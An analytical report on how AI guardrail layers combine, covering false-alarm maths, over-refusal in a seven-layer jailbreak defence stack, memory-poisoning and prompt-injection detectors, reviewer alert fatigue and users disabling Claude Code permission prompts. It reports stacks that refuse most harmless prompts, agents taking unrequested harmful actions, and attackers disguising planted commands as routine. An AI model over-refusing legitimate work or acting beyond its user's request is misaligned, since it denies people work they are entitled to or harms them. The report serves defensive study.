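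| How the layers' errors overlap | Joint miss rate | Stack's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 10% | 2% |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Never | 0% | 10% |

The kind of overlap that makes misses worse makes false alarms rarer. For two layers, the correlation term from the joint miss rate returns with a minus sign:

stack's false alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − φ · √( f₁(1−f₁) · f₂(1−f₂) )

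If two layers each block 2% of harmless items and their false alarms have a correlation (φ) of 0.4, the stack blocks 3.2% of harmless items, compared with just under 4% if the layers were independent. A developer can't get this φ from a test on harmful items. Two layers could miss the same attacks and still block different harmless requests, which would be the worst combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that a layer unlike the others tends to add more false alarms, because it refuses harmless requests that the rest would have let through.

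When the rates are low, the sum of the layers' false alarm rates is a quick and slightly pessimistic estimate of the total for independent layers. One bad layer can account for most of the total. Four layers at 0.1% and one at 5% give a total between 5% and 5.4%, and removing any one of the four good layers would hardly change it. These estimates assume that each layer has the same false alarm rate in the stack as it does alone, which is not always true.

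### False alarms over a long session

The same formula applies to one guardrail that checks many actions. If it wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions and its errors are independent across actions, the share of sessions with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where n is the number of actions it checks.

| False alarm rate per action | 20 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
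| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The middle row uses the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for the judge in Claude Code, 0.4% per action. At that rate, about 55% of 200-action sessions would have at least one false alarm, although the average would be only 0.8 per session.

False alarms that bunch together affect fewer sessions. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the share of 200-action sessions affected could range from 0.4%, if the judge blocked every action in a few sessions and none in the rest, to 80%, if no session had more than one false alarm. Some bunching seems likely, because a project with an unusual setup may trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

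Real sessions may also contain fewer checked actions than their length suggests. In Claude Code, file searches and edits inside the project skip the judge. If half of the 200 actions skip it, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 55% to 33%.

The closest figure from real use comes from Gusto, a company that runs Claude Code with this judge. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial, correct or not. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% would produce that figure if sessions had about 26 checked actions. Short sessions could therefore explain why the figure is below 55%, but so could clustered errors or a different error rate, and Anthropic doesn't give the session lengths.

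How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on whether it ends the session. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm did so. Instead, the judge returns its denial to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way with one retry.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. The real rate is probably higher, because when a task needs the blocked action, the agent's next attempts will resemble the first, and the judge may well block those too.

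### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. In general:

share of alarms that are real = bc / ( bc + (1 − b)f )

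Here b is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the guardrail catches, and f is its false alarm rate. When b is this small, catching more attacks hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the guardrail caught all 100 harmful requests, only 1 in 101 alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 1 in 12 alarms real, and cutting it to 0.01% would make about half of them real.

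A second layer would add an even higher proportion of false alarms. Suppose it has the same rates as the first and is independent of it. It would catch about 5 more harmful requests and block about 9,900 more harmless ones, so only about 1 in 2,100 of the additional alarms would be real. If the two layers tended to miss the same requests, the second would catch fewer than 5. Adding it may still be worthwhile if a single miss could be catastrophic, but the developer should know how many more harmless requests it would block.

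Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flag requests at much lower rates. Cunningham and colleagues compare the latest system's 0.05% with 0.38% for the previous generation, or 500 flags per million requests with 3,800. If 95 of the flags were real in each case, as in the example, about 1 flag in 5 would be real for the new system and 1 in 40 for the old one. These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody outside the company knows the true share of harmful requests.

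### False refusals in an assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the seven-layer stack from their attack tests on harmless prompts. They counted any unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. The table shows the results for Vicuna on 100 harmless prompts from their main benchmark and 400 from OR-Bench, a separate collection for measuring false refusals.

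| | Main benchmark | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no guardrails | 8% | 16% |
| Each of the two text filters | 8% | 16% |
| Probe, early in the network | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Probe, middle of the network | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| At least one layer refuses when tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the layers were independent | 81% | 97% |
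| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

In the separate tests, the layers refused 60 of the 100 benchmark prompts between them. The independence formula predicts 81, so the layers must often refuse the same prompts. Part of that overlap comes from the model, which refuses 8 prompts with no guardrails. Every layer's rate includes the model's own refusals, so the formula counts them seven times. If each layer's total includes the same 8 prompts, counting them once lowers the prediction to about 68. The guardrails' own false refusals therefore overlap much less than the gap between 60 and 81 suggests.

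The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including all 60 that at least one layer had refused when run on its own and 23 that no layer had refused that way. On OR-Bench, it answered 2 of the 400 prompts.

The earlier bounds can't account for this result because they assume that a layer's verdict doesn't depend on the other layers. Two of these layers change how the model generates its answer. The refusal prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator gives it scrambled copies of the request. The model might still answer under either change alone, but under both it may refuse most of the copies, and the aggregator then returns a refusal.

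Alotaibi and Ahmed say this kind of interaction is the cause. They add that the probes read internal states that other layers have already altered. This claim is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original prompt before the refusal prompt and the aggregator act. They report false refusals only for single layers and for the two large stacks, so their results don't show how many the refusal prompt and the aggregator would cause as a pair.

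In this test, adding the other six layers to the guard model raised false refusals on the benchmark from 26% to 83%, with no detectable drop in successful attacks. Without the guard model, those six layers still refused 82% of harmless prompts and let through more than half of the attacks. They might compare better under the second kind of attack, where the refusal prompt was the strongest layer, but the paper gives no results for the full stack under that attack.

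An ordinary product would not refuse 83% of harmless requests. The benchmark pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one on a similar subject, and OR-Bench consists of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The models are also old. With no guardrails, Llama 2 refused half of the benchmark's harmless prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts, and with all seven layers it refused every one. Combining the results of separate tests made the stack look better than it was on both harmless prompts and attacks, and the error would probably be in the same direction for an ordinary product.

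### Why thresholds don't transfer

To keep false alarms low, Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of both text filters and both probes to block 1% of 805 general instructions, which they kept separate from the test prompts. The probe in the middle of the network blocked 1.8% of prompts from that collection, close to the target. But at the same threshold, it blocked 15% of the OR-Bench prompts and 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

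A threshold fixes the false alarm rate only for the harmless items that the developer used to set it. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve, and the developer places the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If another group of harmless items scores 1.7 standard deviations higher on average, about 26% of them will exceed the same threshold. The relative increase is larger for a stricter target. With the threshold set for 0.1%, the same shift would raise the rate to about 8%, or 80 times the target.

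Harmless collections can differ that much because a probe responds to more than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the scores that the probe early in the network gave to random pairs of prompts. When the pair came from two harmless collections, the prompt from one particular collection scored higher 87% of the time. When one prompt was harmful and the other harmless, the harmful prompt scored higher only 64% of the time. That probe is mostly detecting subject or style. The probe in the middle of the network detected harm much better, at 93%, but it also separated the two harmless collections, at 79%.

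Guard models have the same problem. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them on four collections of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues ran some of the same guards on two other collections while testing requests sent as images. The table gives WildGuard's results on text.

| Harmless requests | Share that WildGuard blocked |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of simple instructions | 0.6% |
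| XSTest, safe prompts that sound unsafe | 1.1% |
| WildChat, real chatbot conversations | 5.5% |
| OR-Bench | 8.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' ordinary prompts | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues' difficult prompts | 78% |

The two teams may have set up WildGuard differently, and the last two rows are based on 100 prompts each. Even so, WildGuard's published false alarm rates vary widely. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 1% of the ordinary prompts and 10% of the difficult ones, but it missed more of the harmful requests.

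A guardrail's false alarm rate also depends on where it sits in the system. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guardrails on AI systems that control robots. Llama Guard had a false alarm rate of 2.7% at the perception stage, before the system had made a plan, and 18.4% when it checked the plan. The paper suggests that the physical actions listed in a plan look more dangerous out of context. The system completed 62% of its safe tasks with no guardrail, 59% with Llama Guard at the perception stage, and 45% with a different guardrail that wrongly stopped 27% of plans.

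*Parallax* (2026) shows a plainer mismatch. Its developers applied a classifier trained on prompt-injection text to an agent's proposed actions, such as writing a file or sending an email. With every check switched on, the stack blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, each with maximum confidence. When the developers sent those types of action to an LLM judge instead, the stack blocked none of the 50. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The judge had caused the other 4 false alarms in the first run and happened not to repeat them in the second.

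Researchers can make a similar mistake when they choose test data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects the false alarm rate for a detector of planted memories. The original test used sessions that contained planted memories but where the attack failed. In a new test on 4,160 sessions with only ordinary memories, such as meeting times and project deadlines, the false alarm rate was 41%.

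### Recent rates on ordinary traffic

Lin and colleagues' results also show how often current guard models can block queries from real conversations. Five of the guards they compared blocked 0.2% to 0.6% of Alpaca queries, but 5% to 15% of WildChat queries. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen went from 0.4% to 13%, partly because the test treated its "controversial" verdict as a block. Some WildChat users ask for harmful things, so some of these blocks may be correct.

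PolyGuard blocked 15% of WildChat queries. If a developer used it with Qwen3Guard-Gen on similar traffic and blocked every query that either one flagged, they would block between 15% and 28% of queries, and even 15% is too high for all but a few products.

The same paper reports how often two guardrails raise false alarms together, which is rarely measured. On responses to Alpaca instructions, the PGuard guardrail, which reads a model's internal state, flagged 0.215%, and YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard model, flagged 0.144%. Requiring both to flag a response before blocking it lowered the rate to 0.056%, or 16 responses. If the two guardrails' false alarms were independent, fewer than one joint alarm would be expected. These figures imply a φ of about 0.32 and a rate of about 0.30% under the any-block rule. The φ is a rough estimate because it rests on only 16 joint alarms, and some of those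 responses may have been harmful.

Published false alarm rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a stack that protects connections between AI systems and outside tools. In one run, the false alarm rate was 11.7% when referrals to a human reviewer counted as alarms and 1.5% when they did not. Excluding referrals also lowered the share of attacks caught from 94.8% to 0.8%, so nearly all the protection came from the reviewer, who would have received 68.5% of all traffic.

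In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) simulated four layers for a government chatbot and found a false alarm rate of 13.8%. Letting weaker signals flag a message instead of blocking it reduced what Patil calls the effective rate to 2.9%. Users would see fewer blocks, but someone would still have to deal with the flags.

### Stacked defences for an agent's memory

False alarms don't always compound. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) used only harmless conversations to test four defences against attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory. One defence looked for suspicious phrases, and another checked where each message came from. The other two used LLM judges, one to screen each message before the agent stored anything from it and the other to screen memories each time the agent retrieved them to answer a question.

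The phrase check never fired, and the origin check couldn't because the conversations didn't record where messages came from. The judge that screened messages blocked 9 of 2,250 (0.4%), the same three messages in each of three runs. The judge that screened memories dropped 2.2% of those it saw.

The agent retrieved ten memories for each question. At a 2.2% error rate, the accumulation formula predicts that 20% of questions would lose at least one memory if the drops were independent. The actual figure was 14.9%, or about one question in seven. The formula came fairly close, but its prediction was too high because the drops were somewhat concentrated in the same questions.

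In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only 2 had been dropped for good reason. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the defences, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points.

With all four defences running together, the first judge blocked the same 9 messages and the second dropped 1.3% of memories, affecting 8% of questions. Only computation clearly added up. The two judges increased token use by 1.5% and 3.0% when each ran alone, and by 4.5% together. The other two defences never fired, so this was in practice a stack of two layers with low false alarm rates, and it provides little evidence about stacks whose layers block harmless content more often. Bhowmik cites one such layer from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that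 use tools, where false alarms from a single prompt-injection detector cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69% to 41.5%.

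## Do people still heed warnings after many false alarms?

Some guardrails send suspicious items to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. The reviewer is another layer in the stack, and can develop alert fatigue, which means they pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. False alarms from the other layers then waste the reviewer's time and also make them miss more attacks.

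### The reviewer as a dependent layer

In this invented example, a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags suspicious actions, and a reviewer decides whether each flagged action may go ahead. The developer then makes the filter more sensitive.

| | Original filter | More sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 99 | 990 |
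| Share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer stops | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 72 | 57 |
| Harmful actions let through | 28 | 43 |

The filter's own misses fall from 20 to 5, but the reviewer's misses rise from 8 to 38. If the filter flags a share c of harmful actions and the reviewer stops a share r of those, the combined miss rate is:

miss rate = 1 − c × r

Here c rises from 80% to 95%. The change reduces total misses only if the reviewer still stops more than 76% of the harmful actions that reach them.

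Under the any-block rule, adding a layer can't raise the miss rate if the existing layers' verdicts stay the same, but a tired reviewer's verdicts may change. A new layer that refers items to the same reviewer might catch a few more attacks, while its false alarms lead the reviewer to approve attacks that an older layer had correctly flagged. For the same reason, a reviewer's miss rate at ten alerts a day may be a poor estimate of their miss rate at three hundred.

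### Approval prompts in a coding agent

The best evidence about people who supervise AI agents comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post about the automated judge. Based on the 97% figure, Anthropic thinks many users click through without looking.

A high approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped heeding warnings. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of prompts, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The Codex judge, which does read the actions it reviews, approved 99% of them in the snapshot described earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

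Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage with some dialogues, but a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure attention to danger either. Measuring that would require showing people prompts known to be dangerous and counting how many they stop.

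Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated judge blocked 937 of them (89%).

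The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the number of prompts caused this drop, prompting less often could be safer. For example, if testers saw prompts for only half of the dangerous commands, but saw them early in the session, they would block about 8.5% of all dangerous commands, compared with about 5% if they saw a prompt for every one after 50 other prompts.

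Under the any-block rule, adding the testers to the judge would have cut the judge's misses only from 116 to 110. The testers blocked 6 commands that the judge allowed and approved 800 that it blocked. Both therefore missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their misses were independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the judge blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed.

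The commands the judge missed were probably less obvious to people too, as the difficulty model predicts. The miss correlation φ is only about 0.09, but it couldn't have exceeded 0.14 with miss rates this far apart.

### What the tester experiment can show

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files or projects of their own to lose. They might have been more careful on their own machines. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. They also may not have spent months clicking "approve" in their daily work. These differences could have raised or lowered the result, so 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users stop dangerous commands.

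The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approve quickly, and they had also been working for longer, so impatience or tiredness could explain some of the fall, rather than the prompts themselves. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the 5% is based on.

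The experiment also tested people only on dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would need the false alarm rate as well.

The gap between the testers and the judge is still much too large to be chance, and both faced the same commands. This is good evidence that a person busy with another task may approve even an obviously dangerous command. It doesn't show that the judge is better than someone who reads every command closely. Anthropic said earlier that replacing careful manual approval with the judge is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

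Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated judge. This agrees with the experiment. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. The sample also included only flagged sessions, and neither group includes users who had turned the prompts off.

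### Overriding a useless alert

Hospitals have studied the same problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. Doctors and pharmacists dismiss most of these warnings. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, for example, reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

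Many of those overrides may have been correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who checked the patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug allergy alerts, at least 63% of overrides were appropriate in every study that reported a figure, but for drug interaction alerts the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

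In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 cases of actual or potential drug harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. An override rate that combines the two kinds is therefore almost useless for judging safety.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert had been relevant and, as a separate question, whether the doctor had responded correctly.

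| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't tell whether the response was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 relevant alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| 354 irrelevant alerts | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Although the doctors responded correctly to 92% of the alerts, they overrode 15 of the 28 that mattered, a miss rate of 54%. They did distinguish between alerts to some extent, since they overrode a higher share of the irrelevant ones (96%).

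A correct override doesn't prove that the doctor read the alert. These warnings appeared as text on the ordering screen and required no response, so a doctor who never noticed one would count as having overridden it. Because so few alerts were relevant, ignoring all 382 would have been right about 93% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors were.

Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so their figures don't describe prescribing alerts in general. The 54% comes from only 28 alerts and could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. Before discussion, the three reviewers agreed only modestly on which responses were appropriate. Still, the study measures the share of relevant alerts that doctors dismiss, and a developer would need to know the same figure for a human reviewer.

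### More reminders, fewer accepted

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One is overload, in which too many alerts arrive at once for clinicians to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York and included more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

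The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27%. After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher. Seeing more patients made no detectable difference to acceptance.

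Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Late in the season, many of those patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite did find a decline, with doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

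The evidence for overload comes from comparing different clinicians, so it can't show that a particular clinician would accept more reminders after receiving fewer. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders, which a simple overload account wouldn't predict. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't check the more than one million alerts by hand to see which ones deserved attention.

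A smaller study they cite, which bears more directly on missed dangers, examined alerts about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. It found that the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. For a guardrail stack, this would mean that one layer's needless alerts can make a reviewer dismiss a useful alert from another layer.

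Removing useless alerts should help if overload is the cause, but a lower override rate afterwards doesn't prove that people heed the remaining alerts more often. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists see 1,000 alerts and override 930. If the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, even if they treat every remaining alert as before.

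The force of an alert also matters. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 97% of mandatory alerts led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Hospitals tend to reserve mandatory alerts for the most serious problems, so these figures don't separate the effect of the alert's force from the effect of the problem's seriousness.

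### Nurses and bedside alarms

Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than most guardrails. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which need no action.

A video study at a children's hospital, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured how long 36 nurses took to respond to monitor alarms. It counted alarms as needless if they required neither treatment nor a consultation. The table gives the estimated response time to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room.

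| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care, which is consistent with alert fatigue. But the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. The label "potentially critical" referred only to the type of alarm. On the ward, just 1% of alarms about a patient's condition needed action, so nurses were usually right not to rush.

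In a larger study, the same research group analysed 551 hours of video covering 100 patients and 38 nurses, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to an alarm, but less than a minute when it needed action. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, told HealthDay that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important".

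This is the best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people slower to respond to every alarm. Most of the alarms the nurses heard were needless, yet they quickly reached the patients who needed them. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and they also responded faster if they had already answered an alarm from the same patient. They seem to have used what they knew about the alarm and the patient to decide which alarms could wait.

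Nurses still showed fatigue of some kind, because their response times lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift. Only about half a percent of more than 11,000 alarms needed action, so the finding that nurses answered these in under a minute is based on a few dozen alarms. A sample that small could easily miss a rare but disastrous delay.

### Security analysts

Analysts in a security operations centre sort through alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's network. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%, but that researchers have published few quantitative experiments on how analysts cope. A later survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, so an analyst who closed every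 alert unread would almost always be right.

The survey counts alerts that nobody decided on separately from harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly judged malicious. The two problems need different remedies, because more staff might clear a backlog of unopened alerts but wouldn't help analysts who open an alert and misjudge it.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups of participants to decide whether simulated alarms were real. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms was 40% slower, and its precision, the share of alarms it called real that were real, was 47% lower. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they detected.

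The lower precision doesn't show that people became less careful, because precision also falls when more of the alarms are false. Suppose an analyst correctly accepts 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. When half the alarms are false, 80% of those the analyst accepts are real. When 86% are false, that share falls to 39%, even though the analyst judges alarms as well as before.

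In an earlier write-up, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden, Layman and colleagues suggest that analysts may even benefit from seeing many false alarms, because they learn what normal activity looks like. This suggestion rests partly on personal experience, and the experiment doesn't establish it.

Layman and Roden's participants may have responded differently from Anthropic's testers because judging alarms was their only task. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt interrupted it. Most people who approve an agent's actions are, like the testers, trying to get other work done.

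The way an operations centre presents its alerts can also affect how accurately analysts respond to them. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) had 124 students act as analysts in a real university operations centre and injected two simulated attacks into the traffic. Small changes to the centre's configuration measurably changed how accurately the students identified and investigated the attacks. The students' performance therefore depended partly on their tools, and a miss rate measured under one configuration would have described only that configuration.

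### Response rates and reliability

In laboratory studies, people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, a pattern called probability matching. If 10% of alarms are real, for example, people respond to roughly 10% of all alarms. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain how clinicians respond to alerts.

If a reviewer can't tell real alarms from false ones, matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real could let nearly all attacks through. In the earlier example, only 95 of a guardrail's 10,094 alarms were real, so a reviewer who matched would respond to about 1% of the alarms and stop about one of the 95 attacks. If the guardrail's false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, about half of its alarms would be real, and the reviewer would respond to about half of them and stop about 46 attacks.

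People in the studies above usually did better than this because they could distinguish some alerts from others. The doctors in Seoul followed 5% of all alerts, close to the 7% that were relevant, as matching would predict, though this may be a coincidence because Park and colleagues didn't sample alerts at random. But the doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only 2% of the irrelevant ones. Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of clearly dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. The two groups are different, but the gap suggests at least some testers were reading the commands.

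Overall response rates can therefore follow an alarm's reliability even if people respond to some alarms more than others. How many real dangers they miss depends on how easily they can tell them from needless alerts. A nurse may know from the type of alarm and the patient's history that she should hurry. A developer's prompts look much alike, so the developer has to make the effort to read the command in each one.

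Someone who plants instructions for a coding agent can try to make the resulting command look like the routine ones the user has been approving all day, a kind of deliberate disguise that heart monitor alarms don't involve. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though those were clearly dangerous, so there is little reason to expect people in the same position to catch well-disguised ones.

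## When do people switch safeguards off?

Besides ignoring a guardrail's false alarms, people who are tired of them can disable the guardrail, loosen its settings, move to another product or give up on the task. Each of these responses leaves different evidence.

| Response | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Disabling the safeguard | Logs of who turned it off, when, and how many false alarms they had seen |
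| Loosening its settings | Settings files, with a date for each new exception |
| Moving to another product | The same person's requests to several companies' models |
| Abandoning the task | Conversations that end at a block, plus a follow-up question about whether the person finished the work elsewhere |

A developer can see in its own logs that people have disabled or loosened a safeguard. It can't tell from them whether a user has moved to another product or given up, because the conversation stops in both cases.

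A guardrail can also look better than it is when users leave. Suppose 90 users each see 1 false alarm a week and 10 users each see 20, for an average of 2.9. If those 10 leave, the average falls to 1, although the guardrail hasn't changed.

### Disabled prompts in Claude Code

The best data on how often people disable safeguards come from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking for permission. It also reports that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

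The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Because the 62% includes everyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, neither figure gives the share of users who habitually work without prompts.

These prompts were also unusually indiscriminate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings asked for approval of every file write and shell command, so the false alarm rate on those actions was 100%. The 25% is therefore weak evidence of how many people would disable a guardrail that wrongly stops one action in 250, as Claude Code's automated judge did in Anthropic's test.

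Many users loosened the prompts without disabling them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. Anthropic's wording is ambiguous about whom these two figures cover. They could be shares of all users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed almost all limits, or shares of only those who wrote rules, which would mean that about a quarter of all users did.

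The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% any JavaScript program and 2.6% any command in a new shell. One file can contain several of these rules, so between 14.5% and 31.5% of files had at least one. This range fits the lower reading of Anthropic's figures better, but UpGuard's data are older and count projects, not people. Developers also don't usually publish these files, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

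Of the same files, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security. The product's design also contributes. After a user repeatedly approves similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which can be broad. The user may accept it to get through one task and leave it in place for months. Anthropic's judge now ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode.

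### Other reasons to turn prompts off

A developer who wants to start a long task and walk away may turn prompts off even if they cause few false alarms, because even a justified prompt would halt the work until someone returned.

The developer may also be working in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no access to valuable files or passwords. Anthropic advises developers to skip permission checks only in such environments. Someone who follows this advice has replaced one safeguard with another. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without permission prompts ran in isolation, so the 25% can't be read as the share of unprotected sessions.

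Some users may turn off approvals because they come to trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the increase to growing trust and to users adjusting the product to their preferences. Fatigue from approval prompts would produce the same increase, but it explains the 20% among new users less well, because they had not yet faced months of prompts.

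There is some direct testimony that permission prompts drive people to turn them off. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted the automated judge because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. But this is one customer's experience, reported by the vendor.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this in under 5% of sessions. It had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, and later explained that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

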